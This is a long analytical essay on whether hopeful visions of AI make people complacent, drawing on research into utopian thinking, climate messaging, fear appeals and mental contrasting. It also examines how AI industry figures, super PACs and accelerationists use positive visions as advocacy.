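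Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018), in *Functions of Utopia*, tested which of these happens. They first surveyed three samples of about 100 to 140 people in the United States and Britain. People who placed more value on thinking about ideal societies scored higher on measures of all three functions. In an experiment that followed, people who had just imagined a utopia became more willing to act for change and more critical of their society. This is good evidence that utopian thinking need not make people passive, but it concerns what people said they wanted to do, such as volunteering or giving money. Participants also imagined their own ideal society, which they were bound to like, whereas readers of a published vision get someone else's.

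The kind of utopia also matters. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues gave two groups of people descriptions of different societies to imagine living in. The "Green" society had clean energy, protected wildlife and just enough for everyone to share. The "Sci-Fi" society had great wealth, with "robots and appliances which fulfil almost every possible human need". A third group described an ordinary day in their own lives.

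In an experiment with 124 people, those who liked the Green society more were also more motivated to change their own society, but liking the Sci-Fi society made no significant difference. Participants also received a $1 bonus that they could keep or give to charity. Those who liked the Green society were more likely to give some of it to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, but those who liked the Sci-Fi society were not. The donation test was lopsided because the other choices were a public broadcaster, the Salvation Army and a cancer charity, none of which works toward a world of robots and abundance.

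A second experiment, with 288 people, provides better evidence. Those who read about the Green society were more willing to take environmental action than either of the other groups. The researchers also asked about two goals that might suit the Sci-Fi society. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they cared about a stronger economy, but those who read about the Green society scored higher on improving their own quality of life than those who described an ordinary day. The researchers attribute the Green society's advantage to what they call participative efficacy, the belief that ordinary people can help bring a society about, which was stronger for the Green society. People tend to expect technology to advance anyway, and few can do scientific research.

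Many positive visions of AI look like the Sci-Fi society. Robots do chores, scientists and machines cure diseases, and readers receive the benefits. Even people who find such a future attractive may not know how to help bring it about. A vision of AI would be closer to the Green society if it gave nurses, teachers or local councils a part in building the future it describes. The elected patients' board in the worldbuilding exercise is one example, because someone has to stand for election to it.

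### Good news and bad news about the climate

Researchers were arguing about hope and fear in climate messages before people argued about them in AI. According to *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025), some psychologists warn that messages built only on fear leave people feeling helpless. Others think people need to stay aware of the threat to avoid a false sense of security.

Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested how people responded to a real piece of good news, that global carbon emissions had stopped growing in 2014. In their experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves, felt less distress and were less motivated to help than those who read the pessimistic one. The good news also did not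 make people feel more capable of solving the problem, as Hornsey and Fielding had thought it might.

This is fairly good evidence for the second premise, that people who think things are going well do less. But the reported difference is between the optimistic and pessimistic messages, so part of it may come from bad news motivating people rather than good news relaxing them. Hornsey and Fielding also tested a report of progress rather than a vision. News that emissions have fallen gives readers a reason to think the danger has shrunk, but a description of a city that runs on clean energy in 2045 does not, unless they take it as a forecast. In later experiments, people who imagined a positive future for the climate became more willing to act than a neutral group, because they felt more hopeful.

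Hope can take useful and harmful forms. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey in which researchers distinguished "constructive hope" from "false hope". People with constructive hope agreed that "humanity will rise to the occasion", while people with false hope thought nature would take care of the problem. The researchers also distinguished constructive doubters, who thought most people were unwilling to act, from fatalistic doubters, who thought humans could not affect the climate at all. People with constructive hope or constructive doubt were more willing to sign petitions, contact officials and support climate policies, while those with false hope or fatalistic doubt were less willing.

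The same attitudes are easy to recognize in debates about AI. "The companies will sort it out" is false hope, and "nobody can stop it" is fatalistic doubt. Both imply that there is nothing for the speaker to do. A cheerful vision therefore need not breed complacency as long as it leaves people something to do, and even a gloomy prediction can breed passivity if it leaves them nothing.

The largest test of climate messages suggests that neither hope nor fear has much effect. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The exercise meant to arouse negative emotions raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, the largest effect of any. Writing a letter for a child to read decades later, about what the writer was doing now to keep the planet livable, raised support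 for climate policies by 2.6%. Participants could also get real trees planted by completing pages of a dull number-sorting task. None of the exercises led people to plant more trees, and several, including the negative-emotion exercise, led them to plant fewer.

As in the charity experiments, the exercises were less effective when researchers asked participants to do real work. Alarming messages had the same problem, so it is not particular to hopeful ones. These results suggest that writers of either kind of message should expect little from a single text.

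### Whether doom makes people give up

Supporters of positive visions often respond that stories of doom cause fatalism. Some evidence supports them. Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had 97 students read a news article about global warming that ended either with dire warnings or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more skeptical about global warming after the dire ending. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, Willer explains that such warnings threaten people's sense that the world is "safe, stable and fair", which may lead them to discount the evidence.

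Those students responded with denial, though, whereas a fatalist believes the warning and gives up. The experiment was also small compared with the evidence on the other side. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages changed people's attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which means about 61% of people who saw such a message scored above the average of those who did not. The researchers found no conditions under which fear reliably backfired. Messages worked better when they also described what people could do.

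Most of these messages were about health, where the recommended action is usually clear, such as getting vaccinated or quitting smoking. Someone who reads that superintelligence may kill everyone has no comparably clear action to take. The research on fear therefore gives little support to the claim that warnings about AI generally make people give up, but it doesn't rule out that warnings with no recommended action do.

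### Messages about AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They showed participants news headlines about a possible AI catastrophe, the harms AI already does, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms such as bias. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and people can be very concerned about AI without doing anything about it.

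We have to rely partly on findings about other subjects to judge how hopeful visions of AI affect what people do. The climate studies apply best, because AI safety is also a public problem that no individual can solve. The studies of exams and job searches apply less well, since students and graduates get most of the benefit of their own efforts. Someone who works to prevent a catastrophe gets only a tiny share of the benefit, which makes it more tempting to leave the work to others.

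About half of Americans are already more concerned than excited about AI, so one hopeful story is unlikely to make the public as a whole feel safe. Complacency would do more harm among the far fewer people who build AI or write laws about it, because a few of them can each do a lot to reduce the danger.

Researchers could settle much of this by adapting the experiment with flood-prone towns to AI. They would give each participant a hopeful vision, a warning or the plain facts to read, then ask them to spend an unpaid hour commenting on a draft AI law. If 25% agreed after reading one text and 20% after another, the study would need about 1,100 readers of each text to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twenty times the size of any group in the charity experiments.

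### Mental contrasting

Oettingen's research also supplies the best reply to the complacency argument. In mental contrasting, people picture a wish coming true and then picture the main obstacle to it. Comparing the two prompts them to work toward the wish instead of only enjoying the thought of it. People who picture the obstacle first do not show the same benefit. Fernando, Burden and colleagues found evidence that utopias motivate people in the same way, by leading them to picture an ideal society and then compare their own with it.

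Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001) found that mental contrasting strengthened people's commitment when they thought success likely and weakened it when they thought success unlikely. This is sensible for personal goals, since it saves people from wasting years on something they cannot do. But it could be a serious problem for AI. A reader who gives a good future a 5% chance might look at the obstacles and give up, even though raising that chance to 6% could be worth more than anything else she could do.

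A 2026 replication casts doubt on this part of the theory. FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists it as a failed replication of one of the group's 2012 experiments. Among people with low expectations, those who used mental contrasting did not differ significantly from those who did an irrelevant task. This result also slightly reduces the worry that facing the obstacles will discourage pessimists.

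The method seems to help people reach their goals on average. Wang, Wang and Gai (2021) pooled 24 results on mental contrasting used with "if-then" plans, such as "if my colleague offers me a cigarette, I will go for a walk". They found a benefit of about a third of a standard deviation, but warned that the true figure may be smaller because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. The exercise also worked better when a person guided participants through it than when they followed written instructions. If that holds for visions of AI, a guided workshop will help people more than a report read alone.

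A writer who wants to use mental contrasting has to include a desirable outcome, a present obstacle, and something the reader can do about that obstacle. Suppose a vision describes hospitals in 2035 where AI catches cancers early and independent inspectors test the software every year. The writer could then explain that, in the reader's country today, nobody trains such inspectors and manufacturers choose which test results to publish. A doctor who reads this could ask her own hospital to publish the software's errors. If the writer described only the early diagnoses, she would not learn about the obstacle or what she could do about it.

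It also helps to choose a goal readers can reasonably expect to reach. Few people can judge the odds that civilization will flourish, and many would put them low. A law requiring hospitals to publish their errors is much more believable, and a country could pass it within a few years. A series of such goals would let readers expect success at each step without having to believe that the whole future is safe.

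Several existing exercises come close to this. Existential Hope's worldbuilding worksheet includes prompts for an obstacle and for an action someone could take today, and the AI Pathways reports list tensions within each scenario. In *Shaping ideal futures*, Schippers, de Jong and colleagues propose having people write about the world in five to ten years if nothing changes, then about an ideal world, and compare the two. Participants then set goals, describe how to overcome obstacles, choose a first step for that day, and tell other people about their plans. Schippers and colleagues give no results for the exercise. It also reverses the usual order, since people describe the bad course before the ideal, although they return to it for the comparison.

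Mental contrasting answers the complacency argument, but it doesn't require a hopeful vision. *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues, 2005) found that people can also start from a future they fear and contrast it with something good about the present. For example, a writer could describe a country where AI has ended free elections and then remind readers that they can still vote. It is an open question whether that would get more people to act than a hopeful vision that is honest about obstacles. A hopeful vision has the advantage when people need to know what to build, as they did in the Apollo program.

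### Wise optimism

Michael Nielsen applies a similar idea to science as a whole. He worked largely on AI from 2011 to 2015, and later began to fear that it might lead to human extinction. He says he considered changing careers, becoming an activist against AI, and taking his book about neural networks offline. He decided that such steps would be hasty and wrote a long essay on what he calls wise optimism. A wise optimist wants the benefits of science and technology, such as cures, and regards dealing with their dangers, such as weapons, as part of the work of getting them. Nielsen asks how to gain those benefits "while supplying safety sufficient to ensure a healthy, flourishing civilization".

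Nielsen also explains why the dangers of superintelligence are hard to picture. This is a problem for mental contrasting, which requires people to picture the obstacle in their way, as a dieter might picture the cake in the refrigerator. Nobody can picture a plan that only a superintelligence could devise. If a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence, so skeptics can reply that superintelligence adds nothing new. People who do think of a convincing route may sensibly keep it to themselves. And a sufficiently convincing warning would lead people to prevent the disaster, so events would never confirm it.

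Writers can partly avoid this problem by choosing obstacles that people already understand. Readers can see that companies in a race will cut back on testing, or that a regulator with ten employees cannot inspect a hundred models, without knowing how a superintelligence would escape control. These obstacles are less dramatic than extinction but much easier to act on.

Nielsen warns against the complacency of people who persuade themselves that AI will never turn against its makers and conclude that everything will be fine. He thinks the basic danger is the power AI gives to whoever controls it. Even an entirely obedient system could do enormous damage in the hands of a group such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried to obtain weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. Nielsen expects science to eventually discover what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions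 that a small group could follow to cause a catastrophe, and thinks superintelligence would probably speed this up.

Many hopeful scenarios would fail Nielsen's test. The worldbuilding course and "Good Singularity" both take safe AI for granted, so their readers could reasonably feel that the main danger has passed. To address the risk that worries Nielsen, the scenarios would also have to explain who can use the most powerful systems and what stops any of those users from getting an AI's help to create a plague.

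## Positive visions as advocacy and their use by accelerationists

A vision that leaves out who controls AI is convenient for the people who already control it. Company leaders and investors have written some of the most widely read hopeful accounts of AI, and they stand to make money if readers agree. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with few restraints, can also use hopeful accounts by much more cautious writers.

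Advocacy means presenting a future to win support for a decision, such as repealing a law or building a data center. Exploration means working out what a future would be like to learn whether it is possible and whether people would want it. An essay can do both. Co-optation means using a vision for a purpose its author opposes, usually by repeating the attractive parts and dropping the rest.

Readers can apply four tests to any vision:

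1. Who paid for it?
2. Who gains if people believe it?
3. Does the author describe its costs, and the futures that other people would prefer?
4. What does the author ask readers to do?

The answers do not show whether a vision is accurate. A researcher employed by a drug company may be right that its drug works, and having nothing to gain does not make a volunteer right. Readers can use what they know about who paid and who gains to decide how carefully to check. Checking whether a vision includes drawbacks is more informative, because an author who wants to learn something has a reason to include bad news, while one who only wants support has a reason to leave it out.

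### Andreessen and effective accelerationism

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, that markets spread its benefits, and that more technology can solve any material problem. He looks forward to a population of 50 billion or more, goods as cheap as pencils, and settlements on other planets.

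Andreessen does badly on the test about costs. He lists the harms that people attribute to technology, including lost jobs and greater inequality, under the heading "Lies". He mentions other people's preferred futures only as enemies. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but the names he gives them include "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He asks readers to become his allies and to abandon the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they have good reason to think it safe.

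He answers the question of who gains by citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value, while society gets the rest. But if AI added $5 trillion a year to the world economy, 2% would be $100 billion, which gives investors plenty of reason to want it soon. The estimate is also an average over past American innovations and leaves out harm to bystanders, such as pollution.

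Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one. Meyer (2023) disputed this the day after the manifesto was published, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and later events support Meyer's view. Andreessen and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, have since each given $25 million to a political network that wants light regulation of AI. Their firm also reissued a 2023 podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, on the first day of 2026, an election year.

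Andreessen ends with a list of "patron saints" that starts with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, the pseudonyms of two people who launched effective accelerationism (e/acc), a play on effective altruism, online in 2022. The founders argued from physics that the universe favors systems that capture and use more energy, so civilization should expand its intelligence and energy use as fast as it can. They claimed no special loyalty to biological life. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist whose company designs hardware for AI, so he has a stake in the outcome too.

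Andreessen borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, who wrote in the 1990s that nothing human would make it out of the near future, but Andreessen insists that the machine "works for us". His adoption of the phrase was enough to turn Land's frightening idea into a cheerful one, and a cautious hope could change just as much if another writer adopted it.

### Amodei's reasons for having said little

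Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mostly avoided writing about the benefits of AI until October 2024, when he published *Machines of Loving Grace*. In it he gives four reasons for having held back. He thinks markets will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices can greatly change the risks, so talking about risks does more good. Companies that describe wonderful benefits can sound like propagandists, and he thinks it is bad for the soul to spend too much time promoting what one owns. He dislikes AI leaders who sound like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thinks that talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes a good future seem unreal and brings in one subculture's assumptions about what people should want.

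Amodei's point about markets is an objection to many positive visions, including much of his own. If companies will develop cures because cures are profitable, describing them adds little. He replies that people need something to fight for, because fear alone will not unite them. This argument better supports picturing things that markets may not deliver, such as fair access to medicine or freedom from surveillance. Yet his most confident predictions are about biology, and he calls his ideas for improving democracy "somewhat vague".

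Amodei acknowledges problems much more openly than Andreessen does. He describes what might happen "if everything goes right", sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace, and admits that nobody has worked out how people will earn a living once AI can do everything cheaply. He also accepts that some readers will reject the political choices in his vision. He is less generous to people who decline what AI offers, treating them as an "opt-out problem" and likening them to the anti-vaccine movement, though he does not think it ethical to force them. Some of these people may have a different idea of a good life.

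Amodei mainly asks for an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. Amodei runs an American AI company that would gain from several of these steps, especially building quickly. The strategy may still be right, but his interest in it means this part of the essay needs the most careful checking. The strategy also leaves little room for a future in which democracies and their adversaries agree to slow down together.

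Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, quotes Amodei's hopes for democracy and calls them "true and inspiring", but also considers them part of a global campaign by big technology companies to remove regulation. The charge fits Andreessen better than Amodei, whose company funds a campaign for stronger safeguards. Lavi then offers a hopeful vision not tied to any company, in which every citizen has an AI agent that learns their views and votes on every law. Lavi discusses manipulation and privacy, and admits that leaders powerful enough to set this up would probably not want to give up their power. But a company that supplied the agents would have enormous influence over elections, so Lavi's proposal could also serve the owners of AI.

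### Altman and the DeepMind Institute

In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman (2025) writes that humanity is close to building superintelligence. He expects intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s, while people still love their families and swim in lakes. Altman runs OpenAI, and even *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer".

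Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people read Altman's essay, and summarizes its thesis as AI being "all upside". That is slightly unfair, because Altman warns that even a small misalignment could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use a system. He also wants to solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what people want over the long term, before making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

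The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a better objection in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thinks Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be. For example, Altman gives the loss of whole classes of jobs half a sentence, then says the world will be getting rich enough to consider new policies, without naming any.

Google DeepMind has contributed a platform for essays by many people. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the platform's three directors, Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, all hold senior posts at Google or DeepMind, and that Legg is also its managing editor. People whose employer would profit from AGI therefore choose what appears there.

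The directors discuss dangers, including cyberattacks, biological risks and the loss of control over AI that improves itself. They also publish work that compares alternatives. Of the five launch essays the DeepMind Institute lists, one evaluates eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption, and another is Cave's essay on utopianism. But the directors start from the question of how to build AGI safely, and none of the five essays is about whether to build it at all. The best test of the platform's independence would be whether Legg published a well-argued essay urging Google to stop developing AGI.

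### Advertising for AI

Readers can see who wrote each of these visions and so who stands to gain, which is harder with political advertising. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) writes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Besides Andreessen and Horowitz, its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It had raised more than $125 million by February 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026).

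Super PACs spend most of their money supporting or attacking candidates. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the industry-backed groups aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them. Other campaigns promote AI itself, or policies that would help it grow. The sums in the table are of different kinds, so they can't be meaningfully added.

| Sponsor | Sum | Message |
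|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $6.4 million spent in late 2025 | Data centers bring jobs to small towns |
| Leading the Future | $10 million campaign from November 2025 | Congress should override state AI laws |
| Build American AI | About $50 million in hand in August 2026 | New data centers can benefit communities |
| Taylor Budowich, a former Trump aide | $100 million campaign for the 2026 midterms | Trump's AI agenda will keep America ahead of China |

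Meta's advertisement opens with Altoona, a town of 20,000 people in Iowa, and moves from a diner to a farm to a high school football field. The New York Times' *Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers* (2026) describes the ad's guitar music and its promise of benefits for the local economy. Meta ran the ad series in Washington and eight state capitals, according to Techstrong.it's *Meta Spends Millions to Rebrand Data Centers Amid Growing Political Backlash*. Lawmakers work in those cities, which suggests that Meta cared at least as much about their opinions as about those of people in towns like Altoona.

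When Leading the Future launched its $10 million campaign, its advocacy arm, Build American AI, said the public wanted a uniform national approach (Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, 2025). Build American AI is a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors (Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). Its later campaign for data centers began in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin (Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, 2026). Budowich's campaign also supports efforts to stop state AI safety laws (MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*).

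Build American AI presented its list of 500,000 supporters as a grassroots movement. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect sign-ups, or about a dollar per name. The advertisements asked people to help "beat China". The group has also reportedly paid social media influencers to praise American AI and warn about Chinese AI (IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*). Viewers have no easy way to learn who paid for such a video, and even those who trace it to Build American AI cannot find out who funded the group.

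These campaigns promise jobs and local benefits, and appeal to fear of a foreign rival. They contain little about cured diseases or life in 2045. An exception is "What If", an earlier advertisement by the trade group TechNet about how AI could help solve the greatest challenges of our time. It was part of a $25 million campaign (TechNet's *AI for America is a $25 million initiative*). The industry's campaigners would probably use more long-range visions if they thought these won votes, so they seem to have little need for scenarios like those of the Existential Hope program.

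The election results do not suggest that the money changed many minds. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race in the general election was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told his staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million. Candidates lose for many reasons, though, so the results do not measure how the advertisements affected opinions of AI.

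### How a hopeful claim loses its condition

Accelerationists can co-opt a positive vision without lying. Suppose a doctor writes that medical AI could prevent most cancer deaths by 2045 if independent inspectors test it properly.

1. A journalist shortens this to "AI could prevent most cancer deaths by 2045".
2. An investor who wants to sound confident changes "could" to "will".
3. A lobbyist points out that about ten million people die of cancer every year, so each year of delay costs millions of lives.
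4. A legislator notices that inspections cause delay, and votes to abolish them.

Each person changed only a little, but the doctor's argument for inspections has become an argument against them.

A simple example shows why the condition matters. Suppose a good future is worth 100, any other outcome is worth 0, and each year of delay takes 2 off the value of the good future. Safeguards would take two years and raise the chance of the good future from 50% to 80%. The expected value is 76.8 with safeguards (80% of 96) and 50 without them. But someone who has come to believe that the good future is certain will compare 96 with 100 and conclude that the safeguards only waste two years.

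Writers on AI attach very different conditions to their hopes. The table includes an example from *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026), an opinion piece in *Fortune* by the co-founder of an AI company.

| Writer | Condition | What the writer treats as the main threat to the good future |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | "if everything goes right" | Dangerous AI and powerful autocracies |
| Altman | "and good governance" | Unsolved alignment and concentrated power |
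| Messer | "if we do not screw it up" | Left vague |
| Andreessen | "if we let it" | People who slow AI down |

Andreessen's condition is the reverse of Amodei's, because it requires the people who would guard against the risks to get out of the way. Messer keeps a condition but weakens it by arguing that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous, because that makes them important. A reader who accepts this will ignore anyone who warns that people are screwing it up. Messer also complains that the people spreading fear have something to sell, but so does the co-founder of an AI company.

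The clearest example of a vision losing its safety condition comes from Altman's own blog. In June 2025 he wanted to solve alignment first and then spread superintelligence widely. In September, in "Abundant Intelligence", he suggested that 10 gigawatts of computing power might let AI cure cancer, or else tutor every student on Earth. Nobody wants to choose between these, he wrote, "so let's go build". The choice is less stark than it sounds, because the same computers could do one job after the other. He proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and called computing power the "literal key" to increasing revenue. He did not mention alignment, so someone who read only this post would see a reason to build faster and no reason to be careful. The omission is weak evidence that Altman had changed his mind, since a post about construction does not have to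 repeat every safety concern.

In this example Altman shortened his own argument. Among accelerationists, Andreessen comes closest to borrowing someone else's hope. His manifesto ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch on the "duty to be optimistic". Deutsch says in the quotation that the future is open and everyone is responsible for what it holds, an idea that goes back to Popper. Andreessen follows it with "It's time to build". Deutsch might not object, since he also criticizes the precautionary principle, but Andreessen leaves out Popper's preference for small, reversible steps. Andreessen also lists Kevin Kelly, who proposed protopia, among his patron saints.

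None of this shows an accelerationist taking a vision from Existential Hope and removing its safeguards. The fear that this will happen rests mainly on the themes both sides share, such as abundance, cured diseases and a duty to hope. They differ much more over institutions. "Good Singularity", written at the 2023 workshop, includes a basic income for everyone, while Andreessen thinks a basic income would turn people into "zoo animals". An accelerationist could easily borrow a list of cured diseases, but would have to rewrite a vision that describes in detail who tests AI, who owns it and who can switch it off.

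### The argument that delay costs lives

Accelerationists also have a moral argument, which deserves an answer even if its supporters have money at stake. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. The basic thought is sound, because if a treatment arrives a year late, people it would have saved that year die, and they are as real as the victims of an accident.

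About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year could lead to 30 million more deaths. But about 8.2 billion people are alive today, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. This calculation ignores everyone not yet born and counts all deaths equally, although extinction would kill children as well as the old.

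Counting future generations makes the case for caution much stronger. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom calculated how many lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could. But he concluded that, for someone who wants to maximize total welfare, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Because the universe will last for billions of years, humanity would lose only a small fraction of its potential through even a long delay, compared with all of it through extinction.

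An accelerationist can reply that slowing down would not make AI safer. If careful companies stop while careless ones continue, people wait longer for cures and face as much danger or more. Andreessen also argues that democracies with weak technology lose to autocracies. The disagreement is therefore about whether a particular delay would reduce the risk, which depends on who has to obey it and what they do with the time. Andreessen's word "any" is too strong, because some delays would surely reduce the risk enough. Governments could also slow the most capable general systems while leaving companies free to develop narrow tools for medicine, which would save many of the lives he is worried about.

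### Stories as instruments of power

Several scholars argue that both hopeful and frightening accounts of AI's future narrow what governments consider. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared Andreessen's manifesto with a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence may wipe out humanity, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on the harms AI already does to marginalized people. They examined the future each text describes, its social values, the role it gives to science, and how much control it leaves to people.

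Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three groups treat the path of AI as largely fixed. This leads those worried about extinction toward central control, accelerationists toward rejecting regulation, and some critics of present harms toward seeing reform as futile. Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend more pragmatic regulation. Their comparison is useful, but it covers only one text for each group, so it cannot show that these views changed any government's policy. The charge of fatalism also fits MIRI poorly. Its researchers want an international agreement to halt or strictly limit AI development, which would make no sense if they thought nobody could change AI's path.

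Government documents provide more direct evidence. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such stories can lock countries into a course of action, because governments that have promised a lot and invested heavily feel pressure to deliver. A government in that position might be slow to abandon a project even if the evidence no longer supported it.

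In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) makes a broader accusation against both existential risk research and corporate optimism. Grba argues that predictions of paradise and disaster both spread the industry's message that its technology is immensely powerful, and that institutes close to corporations help spread it. The concern applies to Existential Hope too, since it grew out of the community Grba criticizes. But if hopes and warnings both count as serving the industry, it is hard to say what would count against the claim. One recent test is the campaign against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, so its donors evidently do not think that everyone who talks about the dangers of AI is helping them.

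### Hope in the service of restraint

People who write hopefully about AI do not always want it developed faster. In January 2026, Amodei published a sequel to his hopeful essay, this time about the risks. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) describes the sequel as an attempt to jar readers. On September 12 he said the industry must slow down. Legg, at the DeepMind Institute, called the proposal to slow the release of the most advanced models "worth considering".

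Anthropic also supports Public First, a rival network of super PACs that advocates stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. He lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's victory did not produce a nominee opposed to regulation.

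A company can also gain from restraint. Strict testing rules may cost a large company little while keeping smaller competitors out, and a slowdown would hurt a company less if its rivals had to slow down too. So although Amodei's support for safeguards is good evidence that hope and caution can go together, it does not show that he has set aside his company's interests.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has campaigned for restraint even longer. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, and in 2025 it organized a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. It also gives grants for hopeful visions, including one to Existential Hope. FLI does not sell AI, but it gains politically if people believe they can have most of the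 benefits of AGI without building it. The worldbuilding course that FLI helped create starts from tool AI, which is close to what FLI's campaigners want.

This picture also depends on a condition that people could forget. If tools can provide most of the benefits of AGI, banning AGI sacrifices little. Someone who forgets the "if" will think a ban sacrifices almost nothing, and will have no reason to ask which patients might wait longer for a cure. Funding is relevant on this side too, because in 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars, and his idea of d/acc is the subject of one of Existential Hope's two pathways. There may be no connection, since Buterin's proposal is well known.

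### When advocacy is a fault

Open advocacy is acceptable. Campaigners for universal suffrage wanted votes for everyone, and their readers knew it. A vision becomes misleading when its author hides who paid for it, presents one option as the only one, or leaves out a drawback that would change readers' minds. By this standard, Andreessen is more honest about the purpose of his manifesto than an influencer who hides a video's sponsor, although the video may contain fewer false claims.

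A line at the bottom of an essay disclosing the author's investments does not protect readers much. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some of the advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. They exaggerated even more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised allowed for some bias, but not enough, and did worse than people who had heard no disclosure.

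Changes to the vision itself should work better. A writer can make the safeguard part of the benefit, so that it is hard to quote one without the other. "AI could prevent most cancer deaths if inspectors test it" is easy to quote without the safeguard. It is harder to leave the safeguard out of a story in which an inspector finds that a hospital's AI misses tumors in younger women, the manufacturer has to fix it, and a patient lives as a result. The writer can also say in advance what would show that the safeguard had failed, such as inspectors lacking access to the most powerful systems, and what people should do then.

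Funders could ask someone who prefers a different future to write a reply of the same length, and publish it alongside the vision. An essay about life with superintelligence might appear next to one by a nurse who wants AI to remain a tool, or by a farmer who wants no data center nearby. The funder should commit to publishing both before seeing either. For a grant from FLI, the reply should come from someone who thinks slowing AI development is a mistake.
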